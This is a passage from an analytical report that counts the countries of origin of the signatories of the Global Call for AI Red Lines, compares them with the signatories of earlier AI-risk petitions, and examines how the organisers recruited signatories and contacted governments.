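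The organisers' examples of possible red lines overlap with the Beijing list on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-replication. Others concern things governments and companies can already do with AI, such as mass surveillance, passing off a chatbot as a human, or generating sexual images of children. The organisers note that all 193 UNESCO member states have endorsed the line on social scoring and mass surveillance, so at least one of their examples already has the formal support of most developing countries.

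The deadline is less strict than it appears, because the organisers' own plan for the end of 2026 is a step that would come before an agreement on red lines: either a UN General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint ministerial statement that opens treaty talks. Governments had not agreed on red lines by early December 2026.

### Totals and tiers

Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN. The organisers' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), gave totals of more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations. By July 2026 the organisers claimed more than 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations on the front page of the website. The number of former heads of state and ministers had grown from nine to eleven.

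These totals cover only part of the list. The front page shows 65 featured signatories, and a second page, *Individual Signatories*, has 227 people under "Initial Signatories" and another 454 entries under "All Signatories". The organisers' figure of 300 seems to leave out the 454, since the featured and initial signatories add up to 292 and all three groups to 746. The front page also lists 100 organisations separately, not counting one duplicate.

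The groups differ a good deal. The front page includes a former president of Colombia, and a pupil at an American high school appears near the end of "All Signatories". The table applies the counting rule to the July 2026 copy of the front page and the May 2026 copy of the individual list.

| Listed affiliation | Featured signatories | Initial signatories | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 5 | 5 |
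| Latin America | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Developing Asia, without China, Taiwan, Singapore, Türkiye and the Gulf | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| **Global South, narrow count** | **7 (10.8%)** | **12 (5.3%)** | **16 (16%)** |
| Global South, wide count | 7 (10.8%) | 15 (6.6%) | 18 (18%) |
| China | 4 (6.2%) | 5 (2.2%) | 4 (4%) |
| Taiwan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All other entries | 53 | 206 | 77 |
| Total | 65 | 227 | 100 |

Of the 292 people in the first two columns, 19 (6.5%) are from the Global South on the narrow count, compared with 3.9% on the extinction-risk statement. The wide count adds Fadi Salem of a school of government in Dubai, Stavros Yiannouka of the Qatar Foundation and Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, for a total of 22.

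Four entries are hard to place. Two people from AI Safety Asia and one from the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association are among the other entries because their affiliations indicate a region but no country. Jimena Viveros Alvarez, a former member of a UN advisory body on AI, is also there because her entry does not show where her company is based. Counting all four for the Global South would raise the narrow total to 23, though some of them could equally be counted under China, through Hong Kong.

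### The front page

The seven featured signatories from the Global South are Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia; Ressa, from the Philippines; Francisco Sagasti, a former president of Peru; Gustavo Béliz, a former Argentine minister; 'Gbenga Sesan, who runs the Nigerian digital rights group Paradigm Initiative; Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa; and Adetola Salau, an adviser to Nigeria's education minister.

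Some signatories from the Global South appear near the top of the Global Call. Santos is second on the page, Ressa third and Sagasti sixth, while the first Chinese signatory, Ya-Qin Zhang, is seventeenth. On the extinction-risk statement, Zhang was far ahead of anyone from the Global South. The top of the Global Call makes the list look much more global than the full count supports.

None of the seven is listed for work in computer science. Of the fifteen or so Nobel and Turing laureates, only Santos and Ressa are from the Global South, and both won the Peace Prize. The laureates in physics, chemistry and economics all have posts in North America or Europe. Three of the ten former heads of state or ministers on the page are Latin American, so it was easier for people from developing countries to reach the front page through politics than through science. By contrast, the four Chinese signatories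 on the page are all academics or heads of research institutes, and two of them, Zhang and Andrew Yao, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

The rule for former officials affects the featured total. Santos now chairs The Elders, which has its office in London, and Sagasti holds a UNESCO chair. If every signatory were classified by current employer, and Ressa's professorship at Columbia took precedence over her news site, the total would fall from seven to four. But few people would think of Santos as a British signatory.

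### The initial signatories

Of the 227 initial signatories, 26 currently work at Google or Google DeepMind, eight at Anthropic and four at OpenAI. Google alone has more than twice as many as the whole Global South. None of the companies' chief executives is among them. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, noted that neither Sam Altman nor Dario Amodei had joined, although both had backed the extinction-risk statement. Jackson thought the demand for binding rules was the crucial difference between the two.

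Of the 27 people from the Global South who signed the 2023 statement, 21 were academics, but only three of the 19 in the first two tiers of the Global Call appear mainly as academics: Edson Prestes in Brazil, Alexander Flor in the Philippines and Mamuka Matsaberidze in Georgia. Another seven are present or former officials, including a judge of Senegal's supreme court and a director at the Lagos State education ministry. Eight lead organisations, such as Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub in Kenya and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab in India. The remaining signatory is a consultant at the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services.

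This weakens one version of the charge that the signatories are an elite, namely that those from developing countries are just local members of the international AI research community. It does little to answer another version, because former presidents and supreme court judges belong to an elite in any country, and the leaders of non-profits with an international profile may too.

### Nigeria, India and the missing countries

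The 35 people and organisations in the narrow count come from 19 countries, but six countries account for 22 of them.

| Country | Featured signatories | Initial signatories | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| India | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Brazil | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Colombia | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Nepal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Philippines | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Thirteen countries with one each | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

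The thirteen are Argentina, Bangladesh, Gambia, Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania, Thailand and Vietnam.

Nigeria's eight entries are the biggest surprise, since nobody there had signed the extinction-risk statement. They are not all separate decisions, because Sesan and his organization, Paradigm Initiative, both signed. India's entries likewise include both Aneja and her organization, Digital Futures Lab. South Africa fell from four signatories in 2023 to one in these tiers.

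No person or organisation in the table is identifiably from Pakistan, Ethiopia, Egypt, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Iran, which together have well over half a billion people. The narrow count includes no Arab country, and the wide count adds only the two people in Dubai and Qatar. Nepal, with about 30 million people, has two organisations. With numbers this small, one well-connected campaigner can put a country on the list, so the presence or absence of any single country means little.

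By comparison, six of the 65 featured signatories count as Italian: the former prime minister Enrico Letta; the physicist Giorgio Parisi; Anna Ascani, a vice president of the Chamber of Deputies; the former minister Maria Chiara Carrozza; the ecologist Riccardo Valentini; and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Another nine are initial signatories, mostly professors. That makes 15, or 17 including a mathematician with posts in both Lausanne and Milan and a professor at the European University Institute, an intergovernmental body in Florence.

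Italy has fewer than 60 million people but almost as many names in the first two tiers as the Global South, which has 19 names and more than five billion people. It also has more names than China, which has nine. Italy's total is more likely to be high because one person was assigned to collect signatures there than because of the country's weight in the AI industry. In the credits, the organisers thank Delfina Belli for collecting "key Italian signatories", and Italy is not a leading developer of AI.

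### Why more of the organisations are southern

On the narrow count, 16% of organisations are from the Global South, about three times the 5.3% share among initial signatories. The figure for organisations is less certain, because the front page shows their names and logos without a country. Five of the 16 organisations counted as southern have a country in their names, such as Gambia Participates and AI Safety Vietnam. Most of the others are fairly well known, but a few small companies elsewhere on the list are hard to trace and could also be southern. Miscounting by two or three organisations either way would still leave a clear gap.

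Only a small part of the gap comes from how signatories are counted. The 26 Google employees among the initial signatories are counted individually, whereas an organisation counts once regardless of size. Treating Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as one entry each would reduce the total from 227 to 192 and raise the southern share from 5.3% to 6.3%.

The kinds of organisation that signed explain more. Jackson wrote that many of them were specifically dedicated to AI safety. Most of those are in rich countries. Sixteen of the 100 organisations have a phrase such as "AI safety", "safe AI", "existential" or "catastrophic risk" in their names, and others, including PauseAI, FAR.AI and Apart Research, do similar work. Only one of these groups, AI Safety Vietnam, is in the narrow count. AI Safety Turkey is in the wide count, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is counted under China.

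The other 15 southern organisations work mainly on older problems or on AI policy more broadly:

- **Media:** the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication, the Center for Media Research in Nepal, and Fundación Gabo, a Colombian journalism foundation.
- **Digital and human rights:** Paradigm Initiative and the Centre for Information Technology and Development in Nigeria, LAPIN in Brazil, and the Manushya Foundation in Thailand.
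- **Children:** ChildSafeNet in Nepal.
- **Technology policy and law:** Digital Futures Lab, Future Shift Labs and the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law in India, C Minds in Mexico, and Tech Hive Advisory in Nigeria.
- **Civic participation and development:** Gambia Participates and the Africa Tech for Development Initiative in Nigeria.

ChildSafeNet shows how such a group can come to sign a statement on AI. According to End Violence Against Children's *ChildSafeNet*, it started in 2018 and works on online sexual abuse, cyberbullying, phishing and gaming addiction. Generative AI has since become part of these problems. UNICEF's *A safer digital world* describes an event where ChildSafeNet's founder, Anil Raghuvanshi, spoke about children's safety online. It lists harmful content and cyberbullying among the risks to children, and cites a survey in which 82% of respondents who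 used generative AI did so for education. A group like this has reasons to want limits on AI whether or not it expects AI to cause human extinction.

Paradigm Initiative had similar reasons to sign. It works on digital rights and inclusion from offices in six African countries, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *‘Gbenga Sesan*, so mass surveillance was already part of its field. It is based mainly in Lagos. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a public event on digital policy that it planned there with Tech Hive Advisory, so at least two of the four Nigerian organisations already knew each other. The Mott Foundation's *Promoting Digital Inclusion and Rights in Africa* records a $250,000 grant from the American foundation to Paradigm Initiative for 2025–2027. The grant is for digital rights work and is not evidence that the funder had any part in the decision to sign, though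 a critic could see it as Western influence.

The wording of the call probably helped attract signatories. In a discussion of *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* on the forum LessWrong, one of the organisers wrote that they had hesitated over the word "extinction" but decided not to centre the message on it because that "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". They preferred to write about losing meaningful human control, which early signatories told them was more concrete for policymakers.

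The organisers' judgement deserves some weight because they had talked to potential signatories, but it is hard to check. The extinction-risk statement lists only individuals, so nobody knows how many media or digital rights groups would have signed it. Two former leaders, Baburam Bhattarai of Nepal and Kersti Kaljulaid of Estonia, did sign it despite the word "extinction". The southern organisations may have signed mainly because somebody asked them, since two of the Global Call's staff worked on outreach to civil society.

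The organisations are the list's strongest evidence that interest in red lines extends beyond wealthy countries and AI specialists. But a signature does not show how many people an organisation represents, or whether its members had any say in the decision to sign. The list gives a student group in Wisconsin the same weight as a national network of Bangladeshi NGOs.

China's four organisations differ in that they all work on AI itself: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Z.ai also builds large models, and its founder, Jie Tang, signed separately. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not sign as companies.

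### The later list

The 454 entries under "All Signatories" are more like an open petition. The organisers ask for people of some standing, but these entries include high-school pupils, a parish priest and a member of a French fire service. Some people give only a first name, and one doctoral student appears twice in a row.

Since many of the affiliations are obscure, a sample is more practical than a full count. Taking every fifth entry, starting with the fifth, gives 90 names:

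| Listed affiliation | Entries in the sample |
|---|---|
| United States | 15 |
| France | 12 |
| Italy | 9 |
| **Global South, narrow count** | **7 (7.8%)** |
| Germany | 5 |
| Canada | 4 |
| Türkiye | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 |
| China | 1 |
| Singapore | 1 |
| Other countries | 12 |
| Unassigned | 18 |

Brazil has two of the seven southern names, and Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico, Morocco and South Africa have one each. Adding Türkiye and Singapore brings the wide count to 11, or 12.2%. With a sample of only 90, the narrow share for the whole group could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%. The unassigned entries add to the uncertainty because most list a small company with no obvious location, and some may well be in developing countries.

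Southern names are more common near the start of the list. Five of the seven in the sample are among its first 24 people, and the other two are among the remaining 66. In a reading of all 454 entries, the pattern was similar, with at least 17 southern names in the first 120 and roughly 15 to 20 in the remaining 334. On the extinction-risk statement, by contrast, southern names were most common towards the end. If the Global Call's list is roughly in order of signing, the share of signatories from the Global South fell as the list grew.

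Several early signatories are affiliated with organisations in the table. Raghuvanshi signed in addition to ChildSafeNet, and the early names also include staff of Paradigm Initiative, Gambia Participates and the Center for Media Research in Nepal. They widen the call's support a little, but they are not independent of the organisations already counted.

France and Italy account for 21 of the 90 names in the sample, or 23%. The French signatories have a fairly ordinary mix of occupations. In the full list, five give the national education system as their employer, and others include an archivist, students, researchers and employees of large companies. The Italians are mostly academics and researchers, and three of the nine in the sample work for Italy's National Research Council.

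The Turkish names are clustered in the list. In one run of ten consecutive entries, seven people have affiliations in Türkiye, including staff of universities in İzmir and Istanbul and of the state research council TÜBİTAK. They probably learned of the call at about the same time, possibly through the local group AI Safety Türkiye, which announced its own signature in *Global Call for Red Lines*, a post arguing for binding international rules. The choice between the narrow and the wide count matters more for this part of the list than for the others, mainly because of these names.

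### People who signed both statements

Many of the better-known signatories had also signed the extinction-risk statement. The names of 20 of the 65 featured signatories and 63 of the 227 initial signatories match names in the Center for AI Safety's October 2024 copy of that statement. Together they make up 28% of the first two tiers and include Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dan Hendrycks.

The overlap is much smaller for the Global South outside China. Of the 19 signatories from these countries in the first two tiers, only Flor and Matsaberidze had signed the 2023 statement, and none of the seven on the front page had. Four of the nine Chinese signatories in the same tiers had signed it: Zhang, Yi Zeng, Brian Tse and Xianyuan Zhan.

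Three of the 27 southern signatories of 2023 also signed the Global Call: Flor, Matsaberidze and the Brazilian diplomat Eugenio Vargas Garcia. That is 11%, compared with about 14% of everyone on the 2023 list, which does not suggest that the southern signatories were unusually reluctant to sign again. Bhattarai, Luis Videgaray and all four academics at South African universities did not sign the Global Call, but neither did most of the Americans and Europeans who signed the earlier statement.

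Garcia is now the technology ambassador of Brazil's foreign ministry and one of the few serving diplomats to sign. But he is listed as Eugenio Garcia far down the "All Signatories" section, outside the two tiers that seem to make up the organisers' total of prominent figures.

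## How the Global Call recruited its signatories

The Global Call began as a small project in Paris. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the executive director of CeSIA, drafted the first versions in February 2025, the month of the French government's AI Action Summit. Some of his colleagues expected to finish within ten days of the summit, but the work took seven months. The list of signatories reflects the people the team knew or brought in during that time.

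### From a draft in Paris to the UN

The organisers point to earlier signs that red lines were popular. A launch-day article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, cites a consultation of citizens and experts for the Paris summit and a separate poll of civil society. The article does not break down the participants by country, so it is unclear how much say people in the Global South had in choosing the subject.

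The Global Call for AI Red Lines thanks 14 people by name on its website for comments on the drafts, and most of them work on AI safety in Europe or North America. It also singles out three Western partner organisations for their feedback: the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and SaferAI.

Participants in ML4Good, a training programme that Segerie founded, also commented on the text and may have been a more mixed group of readers. The programme has run more than twenty times in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere, according to Segerie's CV (2026), but the credits do not show which courses the commenters attended.

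Segerie coordinated the project until July, when The Future Society became a partner. Its staff took over the general management of signatories, and Niki Iliadis, its director of global AI governance, became the other lead organiser. The launch was on 22 September, which left less than three months to build contacts in countries where the organisers had none.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines press release names a third organiser, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founder, Stuart Russell, and its executive director, Mark Nitzberg, had endorsed the project early on. The release says CeSIA is based in Paris. It lists no head office for The Future Society, whose team it describes as "based around the world" and advising American, European and global policymakers. Another 20 organisations were partners.

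The press release calls the range of signatories unprecedented because it extends beyond AI scientists to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy. This claim is about professions, and although the organisers may have cared about regions too, they did not use them to promote the call.

### Who looked for whom

According to the campaign's credits, Florent Berthet and Manuel Bimich identified key signatories, and Delfina Belli collected the Italian ones. Iliadis and Anoush Tatevossian contacted policymakers and civil society organisations, while Felix Dorn helped reach AI companies. Tereza Zoumpalova managed signatories for The Future Society, with help from two fellows in the final phase.

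Nobody is named for Africa, Latin America or Asia. Italy is the only country with its own recruiter.

Some signatories also recruited others, including five given particular thanks in the credits: Sören Mindermann of the International AI Safety Report, Fabien Roger of Anthropic, Edward Yee of FAR.AI, and Tom Shaul and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. Google supplied more of the initial signatories than any other company, which is unsurprising given that two of these recruiters were at Google DeepMind.

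The advisers had connections to the earlier statements. One was Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, whose involvement may help explain why more than a quarter of the people in the first two tiers had also signed the extinction-risk statement. Another, Fynn Heide, runs the Safe AI Forum and so had contacts among senior Chinese scientists. The credits do not record whether he approached any of them.

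The credits show that the organisers divided the work mainly by profession, with Italy as an exception. They don't show that nobody looked for signatories in the Global South, since they were written to thank people and not to describe their jobs. Berthet and Bimich's key signatories could have included the former presidents of Colombia and Peru, and the people working on civil society presumably wrote to organisations in many countries.

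The order of the organisations on the front page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* offers some evidence of how they were recruited. The first 63 are in roughly alphabetical order, from 10Billion to the Worldwide Alliance for AI & Democracy, and the other 37 are in no obvious order. The alphabetical group is probably close to the launch list, since the organisers announced about 70 organisations at launch. Most of the others probably joined later.

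On the narrow count, 13 of the first 63 organisations (21%) are from the Global South, compared with three of the other 37 (8%). The numbers are small and the dating is a guess, but the difference suggests that southern organisations joined mainly because someone contacted them before the launch, and that the publicity afterwards attracted mostly organisations in richer countries. If so, a recruiter for Africa or South Asia might have made a large difference.

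### Translations, Maria Ressa and local groups

The organisers took some steps that could have brought in people outside their own networks. Volunteers or staff translated the call into German, Japanese, Italian, Portuguese, Swahili and Spanish, according to the credits, and there is also a French version. Spanish, Portuguese, Swahili and French are spoken across most of Latin America and much of Africa. The credits list no translation into Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian or Chinese.

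The translations cover only part of what a signatory needs. On the French page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the call is in French, but the instructions for signing and the answers to common questions are in English. A French speaker could read what the call asks for but would need English to study the examples of red lines.

English may have mattered more than any translation. Of the 35 southern people and organisations in the first two tiers and the organisation list, 19 are from countries where English is widely used in government, such as Nigeria, India and the Philippines. Only two are from Kenya and Tanzania, where a Swahili text would be most useful, and both signatories may well have read the call in English. Eight are from Latin America, but three of those are former presidents or ministers whom the organisers probably approached directly.

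Maria Ressa announced the call at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary, after Arthur Grimonpont pitched the idea to her. This gave the campaign a prominent speaker from the Global South. Yoshua Bengio later presented the call to the Security Council. Ressa's announcement had no clear effect on signatures from the Philippines. The only other Filipino signatory in the first two tiers is Alexander Flor, who had already signed the extinction-risk statement.

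Three days after the announcement, the organisers presented the call at UN headquarters, at an event hosted by AI Safety Connect, a series of meetings started by two co-founders of The Future Society. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes opening remarks by S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's technology ministry, and a panel with a representative of Brazil's government.

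Krishnan described AI as a democratising force, with widely accessible data, algorithms and education. The panel on red lines consisted of Iliadis, Segerie and the American physicist Anthony Aguirre. The event therefore presented the call to southern officials, but the article does not report any endorsements from them.

Civil society groups spread the call further. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, an organisation that helps non-profits use AI, explains the campaign to other activists. Wang describes AI4NGO's work as "amplifying excluded voices" in policy debates, which is AI4NGO's own aim and not a description of how the organisers recruited signatories. AI4NGO is not among the organisations that signed.

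In a post for a Turkish audience, AI Safety Türkiye acknowledges that the country has a busy agenda but argues that AI still deserves attention. People in countries hoping to catch up may worry that red lines would mean halting AI development. The group says they would not, and that preventing the risks is necessary to get the benefits.

The post says readers have a right to demand AI that benefits them, but does not ask them to sign. If the group was responsible for the run of Turkish names on the later list, it probably also contacted people in other ways.

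### Leaving out the word "extinction"

The most deliberate step in recruiting signatories was the choice of wording. Segerie told a disappointed reader on LessWrong that centring the text on extinction would have put off most heads of state and organisations. He wrote that the aim was to build the broadest and most influential coalition possible. He also argued that losing meaningful human control comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, so a text about control also covers them.

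The choice probably affected the mix of countries, though that was not its stated purpose. The Global South is best represented on the list among heads of state and organisations. Of the 19 individuals from the Global South in the first two tiers, 15 are current or former officials or lead organisations. If Segerie is right about whom the word would have put off, using it would have kept many southern signatories off the list.

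Some readers agreed with the decision. One thought extinction was too vague to persuade policymakers without evidence that AI was about to improve very quickly. Another preferred to talk about "disempowerment", because what happens after humans lose control is more speculative and invites comparisons with science fiction.

A more serious objection came from a reader who thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, should be the most important red line. The reader asked whether the organisers had left it out of their examples in order to get signatures, and worried that avoiding the subject would make it seem less respectable. Segerie replied that a red line on self-improvement would apply to the systems that come before superintelligence.

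This answer depends on how well self-improvement is defined. The reader pointed out that AI companies already use AI in their own research, and that a human who merely approves the AI's decisions might not slow it down much. The organisers later published a separate text on the issue. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges limits on recursive self-improvement.

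The organisers had cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate. A reader also objected to this example, saying that the treaty had no means of verification and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. Segerie acknowledged the problem and said it was why the call asks for verification and enforcement.

One reader objected to the whole method of recruiting prominent people, writing that winning a Nobel Prize or leading a country does not show that someone understands AI, and that real change would have to come "from the streets and the homes". Another reader liked the focus on prominent people because a mass movement might be harder to control. The first reader's objection is close to the charge of elitism, but it concerns status rather than geography. Nobody in the discussion seems to have asked which countries the signatories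 came from.

At least one person in the LessWrong discussion signed the Global Call after reading the explanation. Many of the forum's readers already follow AI safety, so posting there is unlikely to have done much to improve the balance of countries among signatories.

### What the entry rule does

The website does not define the "significant standing or achievement" that the organisers ask of signatories, so the people who review the forms have to decide who has it.

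A rule like this could easily favour rich countries. A reviewer in Paris will recognise the standing of a Harvard professor or a Google director but may never have heard of the leading digital rights group in Dar es Salaam. Scientific prizes are an even narrower measure, as the laureates on the front page show.

Political standing is spread more evenly across the world, because every country has ministers and many have former presidents. This is probably why the Global South has a larger share of the featured signatories than of the initial signatories, who include many more professors and company staff. The rule's effect therefore depends on which kind of achievement the organisers look for.

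The rule may also make the list less Western. The AI safety movement has many supporters in the United States and Europe, and an open petition could collect thousands of signatures from them in a few days. The organisers required signatories to have some standing, which gave a Nepalese children's charity more weight than it would have had in an open petition.

The later list includes high-school pupils, so the reviewers have not been strict. They would presumably have accepted a small group in Nairobi too, if it had known about the call and applied. The rule alone therefore does little to explain why there are so few southern signatories. Its vagueness could still discourage people who underestimate their own standing, but there is no way to count them.

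### Workshops and diplomats since the launch

After the launch, the organisers turned from recruiting signatories to contacting governments. By mid-2026 they reported that they had been in contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and had held six workshops in five countries within about six months. The table shows which Global South governments the published accounts link to each workshop, and it also includes Singapore.

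| Workshop | Setting | Governments named |
|---|---|---|
| New York, October 2025 | Alongside the UN General Assembly | None |
| London, December 2025 | Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law | None |
| Singapore, January 2026 | AAAI, an AI research conference | None |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Alongside the India AI Impact Summit | Brazil, Singapore |
| Paris, February 2026 | Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, at UNESCO | None |
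| Paris, March 2026 | Sciences Po, before the G7 summit | Possibly India |

Across all the workshops, the organisers list representatives from Brazil, India, Singapore, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO. Only Brazil and India are in the narrow count. The list includes no African government and only Brazil's from Latin America. The other diplomats from the "over twenty countries" could include some from Africa or elsewhere in Latin America, but the organisers have not named those countries. They do not name the American or Chinese government either, so the follow-up looks more like a project of Europe and a few middle powers than of the two AI powers.

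Brazil's part is the best documented. Guilherme Fitzgibbon Alves Pereira, the special adviser on AI at Brazil's foreign ministry, was one of nine speakers at the Delhi workshop on 18 February, according to AI Safety Connect (2026). Three of the others were from CeSIA or The Future Society, and the rest were from Europe, Japan and Singapore. The workshop was part of an invitation-only event at a hotel, whose supporters included the Future of Life Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

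It is less clear whether the Indian government took part. No Indian official is among the speakers for Delhi, and Segerie does not include India in a list of governments whose officials took part there. CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026) mentions Indian participants at the Sciences Po discussion, but it groups them with "diplomats and experts" from several countries without specifying which they were. The Indian government may have sent someone to another workshop, but holding a meeting in Delhi does not show that the government attended.

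The largest documented workshop was in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that 76 experts from 16 countries took part, including people from AI companies, national AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO. It does not name the countries.

The organisers say that six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The London participants also discussed human rights and justice. They wanted to prohibit AI that profiles people for their political beliefs, and to give everyone a way to challenge decisions about matters such as welfare or asylum. The digital rights groups that signed from Nigeria, Brazil and Thailand work on similar issues. Human rights and justice may be missing from the six shared subjects only because they did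 not come up at every workshop, but their absence shows how the choice of participants can affect which red lines seem universal.

The London participants broadly agreed that waiting for an ambitious treaty was less practical than working through existing coalitions and laws. Some doubted that UN processes could produce strong rules on autonomous weapons with so many non-democratic states involved. They also saw summits as places where "influential economies can align on emerging norms", which other countries could use as templates.

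This may be the quickest route, but it disadvantages the Global South, whose governments have far more votes in the UN General Assembly than seats at the G7 or the OECD. The participants suggested model laws that each country could adapt, which would give poorer states some control over the result, though less than if they helped write the first version.

The organisers still see a role for the UN and for leadership from smaller countries. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from CeSIA, asks which governments could champion an agreement and mentions Costa Rica, which worked with Spain on the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It also proposes surveying civil society organisations or holding citizens' juries to decide which red lines should come first. That would give southern organisations a say in the content, which they did not get by signing the call.

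The organisers had hoped states would endorse some initial red lines at the Delhi summit. Delegations from more than 80 countries attended, but they agreed only to voluntary measures, which CeSIA complained about in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. CeSIA attributed this partly to the Trump administration's rejection of global AI governance, and argued that other countries could go ahead without the United States.

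## Open petitions: the pause letter, the superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, has backed three texts that almost anyone could sign: the pause letter of March 2023, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The first two have far more signatures than the Global Call, whose organisers review each submission. The institute does not appear to have published a breakdown of signatories by country for any of the three.

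The table applies the counting rule to names listed with enough information to place them. The declaration's figures are approximate because many endorsers list only a small company with no obvious location.

| Names counted | Total | Global South, narrow count | Global South, wide count | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter: start of an early list | 236 | 11 (4.7%) | 11 (4.7%) | 1 |
| Superintelligence statement: people named in the institute's publicity | 32 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
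| Declaration: organisations | about 290 | about 10 (3%) | about 14 (5%) | 1 or 2 |
| Declaration: individuals | about 850 | about 45 (5%) | about 50 (6%) | 1 or 2 |

### The pause letter

The letter called for a six-month pause and for AI laboratories to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. These demands applied to a handful of companies, but anyone in the world could sign through a web form. The institute also offered the text in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese.

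Even the number of signatures is uncertain. The letter's page shows 31,810, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote of more than 30,000, but *Why They're Worried*, from June 2023, gives over 50,000. The higher figure may include signatures that the Future of Life Institute had not yet checked, since the institute at one point paused the list because of high demand. After people added false names, the institute vouched only for the signatories at the top of the list. It also reported more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, but this breakdown by job doesn't show where they work.

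Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog post, reproduces the start of an early list of the pause letter's signatories, with affiliations. It has 237 entries for 236 people, because the head of Getty Images appears twice. Eleven people (4.7%) are from the Global South: two each from Chile, India and South Africa, and one each from Bangladesh, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Uruguay. The extinction-risk statement, launched two months later, had almost the same share just after its launch (4.8%). At least three of the eleven, Benjamin Rosman, Hema Murthy and Norman Swazo, signed both.

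Only one of the first hundred entries is from the Global South, compared with ten of the other 137. The extinction-risk list has a similar pattern. The only signatory from China in this part of the list is a professor in Hong Kong. But *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American research institute MIRI, notes that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, so the copy is missing at least one name from mainland China.

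Applying the 4.7% to all 31,810 signatures would be a mistake. The institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publication, and many of the early signatures probably came from that effort. The people who found the form on their own could have come from quite different places.

### Interviews with early signatories

*Why They're Worried*, the only study that asked signatories of the pause letter about their reasons, also contains little about geography. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote it for a course at MIT. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, because they thought MIT signatories would be more likely to receive a message from an MIT address. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories.

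Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that the sample was very small and biased. They report that the interviewees "spanned five continents" but give no figures by country, and neither of their questionnaires included a question about where people lived.

Their acknowledgements name 27 people, one of whom had not signed the letter. Of the other 26, Rosman in Johannesburg and Alejandro Bernardin, a computational biologist in Santiago, have affiliations in the Global South. Arvind Tiwary, who founded Sangennovate, may be a third, but the study does not give the company's location. Two or three out of 26 is a higher share than on the early list, but the sample is too small to mean much, and the extra emails to MIT would have made it more American.

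Under the heading "AI Colonialism", Struckman and Kupiec discuss harm to poorer countries, including low pay for people who label training data and the distress of content moderators, some of whom sued Meta in Kenya. On this subject they quote Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol; Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British firm; and Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft executive and the one person who had not signed. They quote nobody from the Global South. Some Western signatories evidently cared about these workers, but this doesn't show that the workers themselves supported the letter.

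### The Statement on Superintelligence

The 2025 statement is much shorter and more demanding. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The text does not specify which public would have to agree or how to measure its support.

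Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement. It passed 15,000 signatures on its first day and had almost 65,000 by the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The largest published total, 134,015, is about four times that of the pause letter. The institute's usual checks on signatures do not include where signatories live.

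Its signatories spanned an unusual political range. Fortune (2025) pointed to Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Mike Mullen, the top US military officer under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and seven former members of Congress from both parties also signed.

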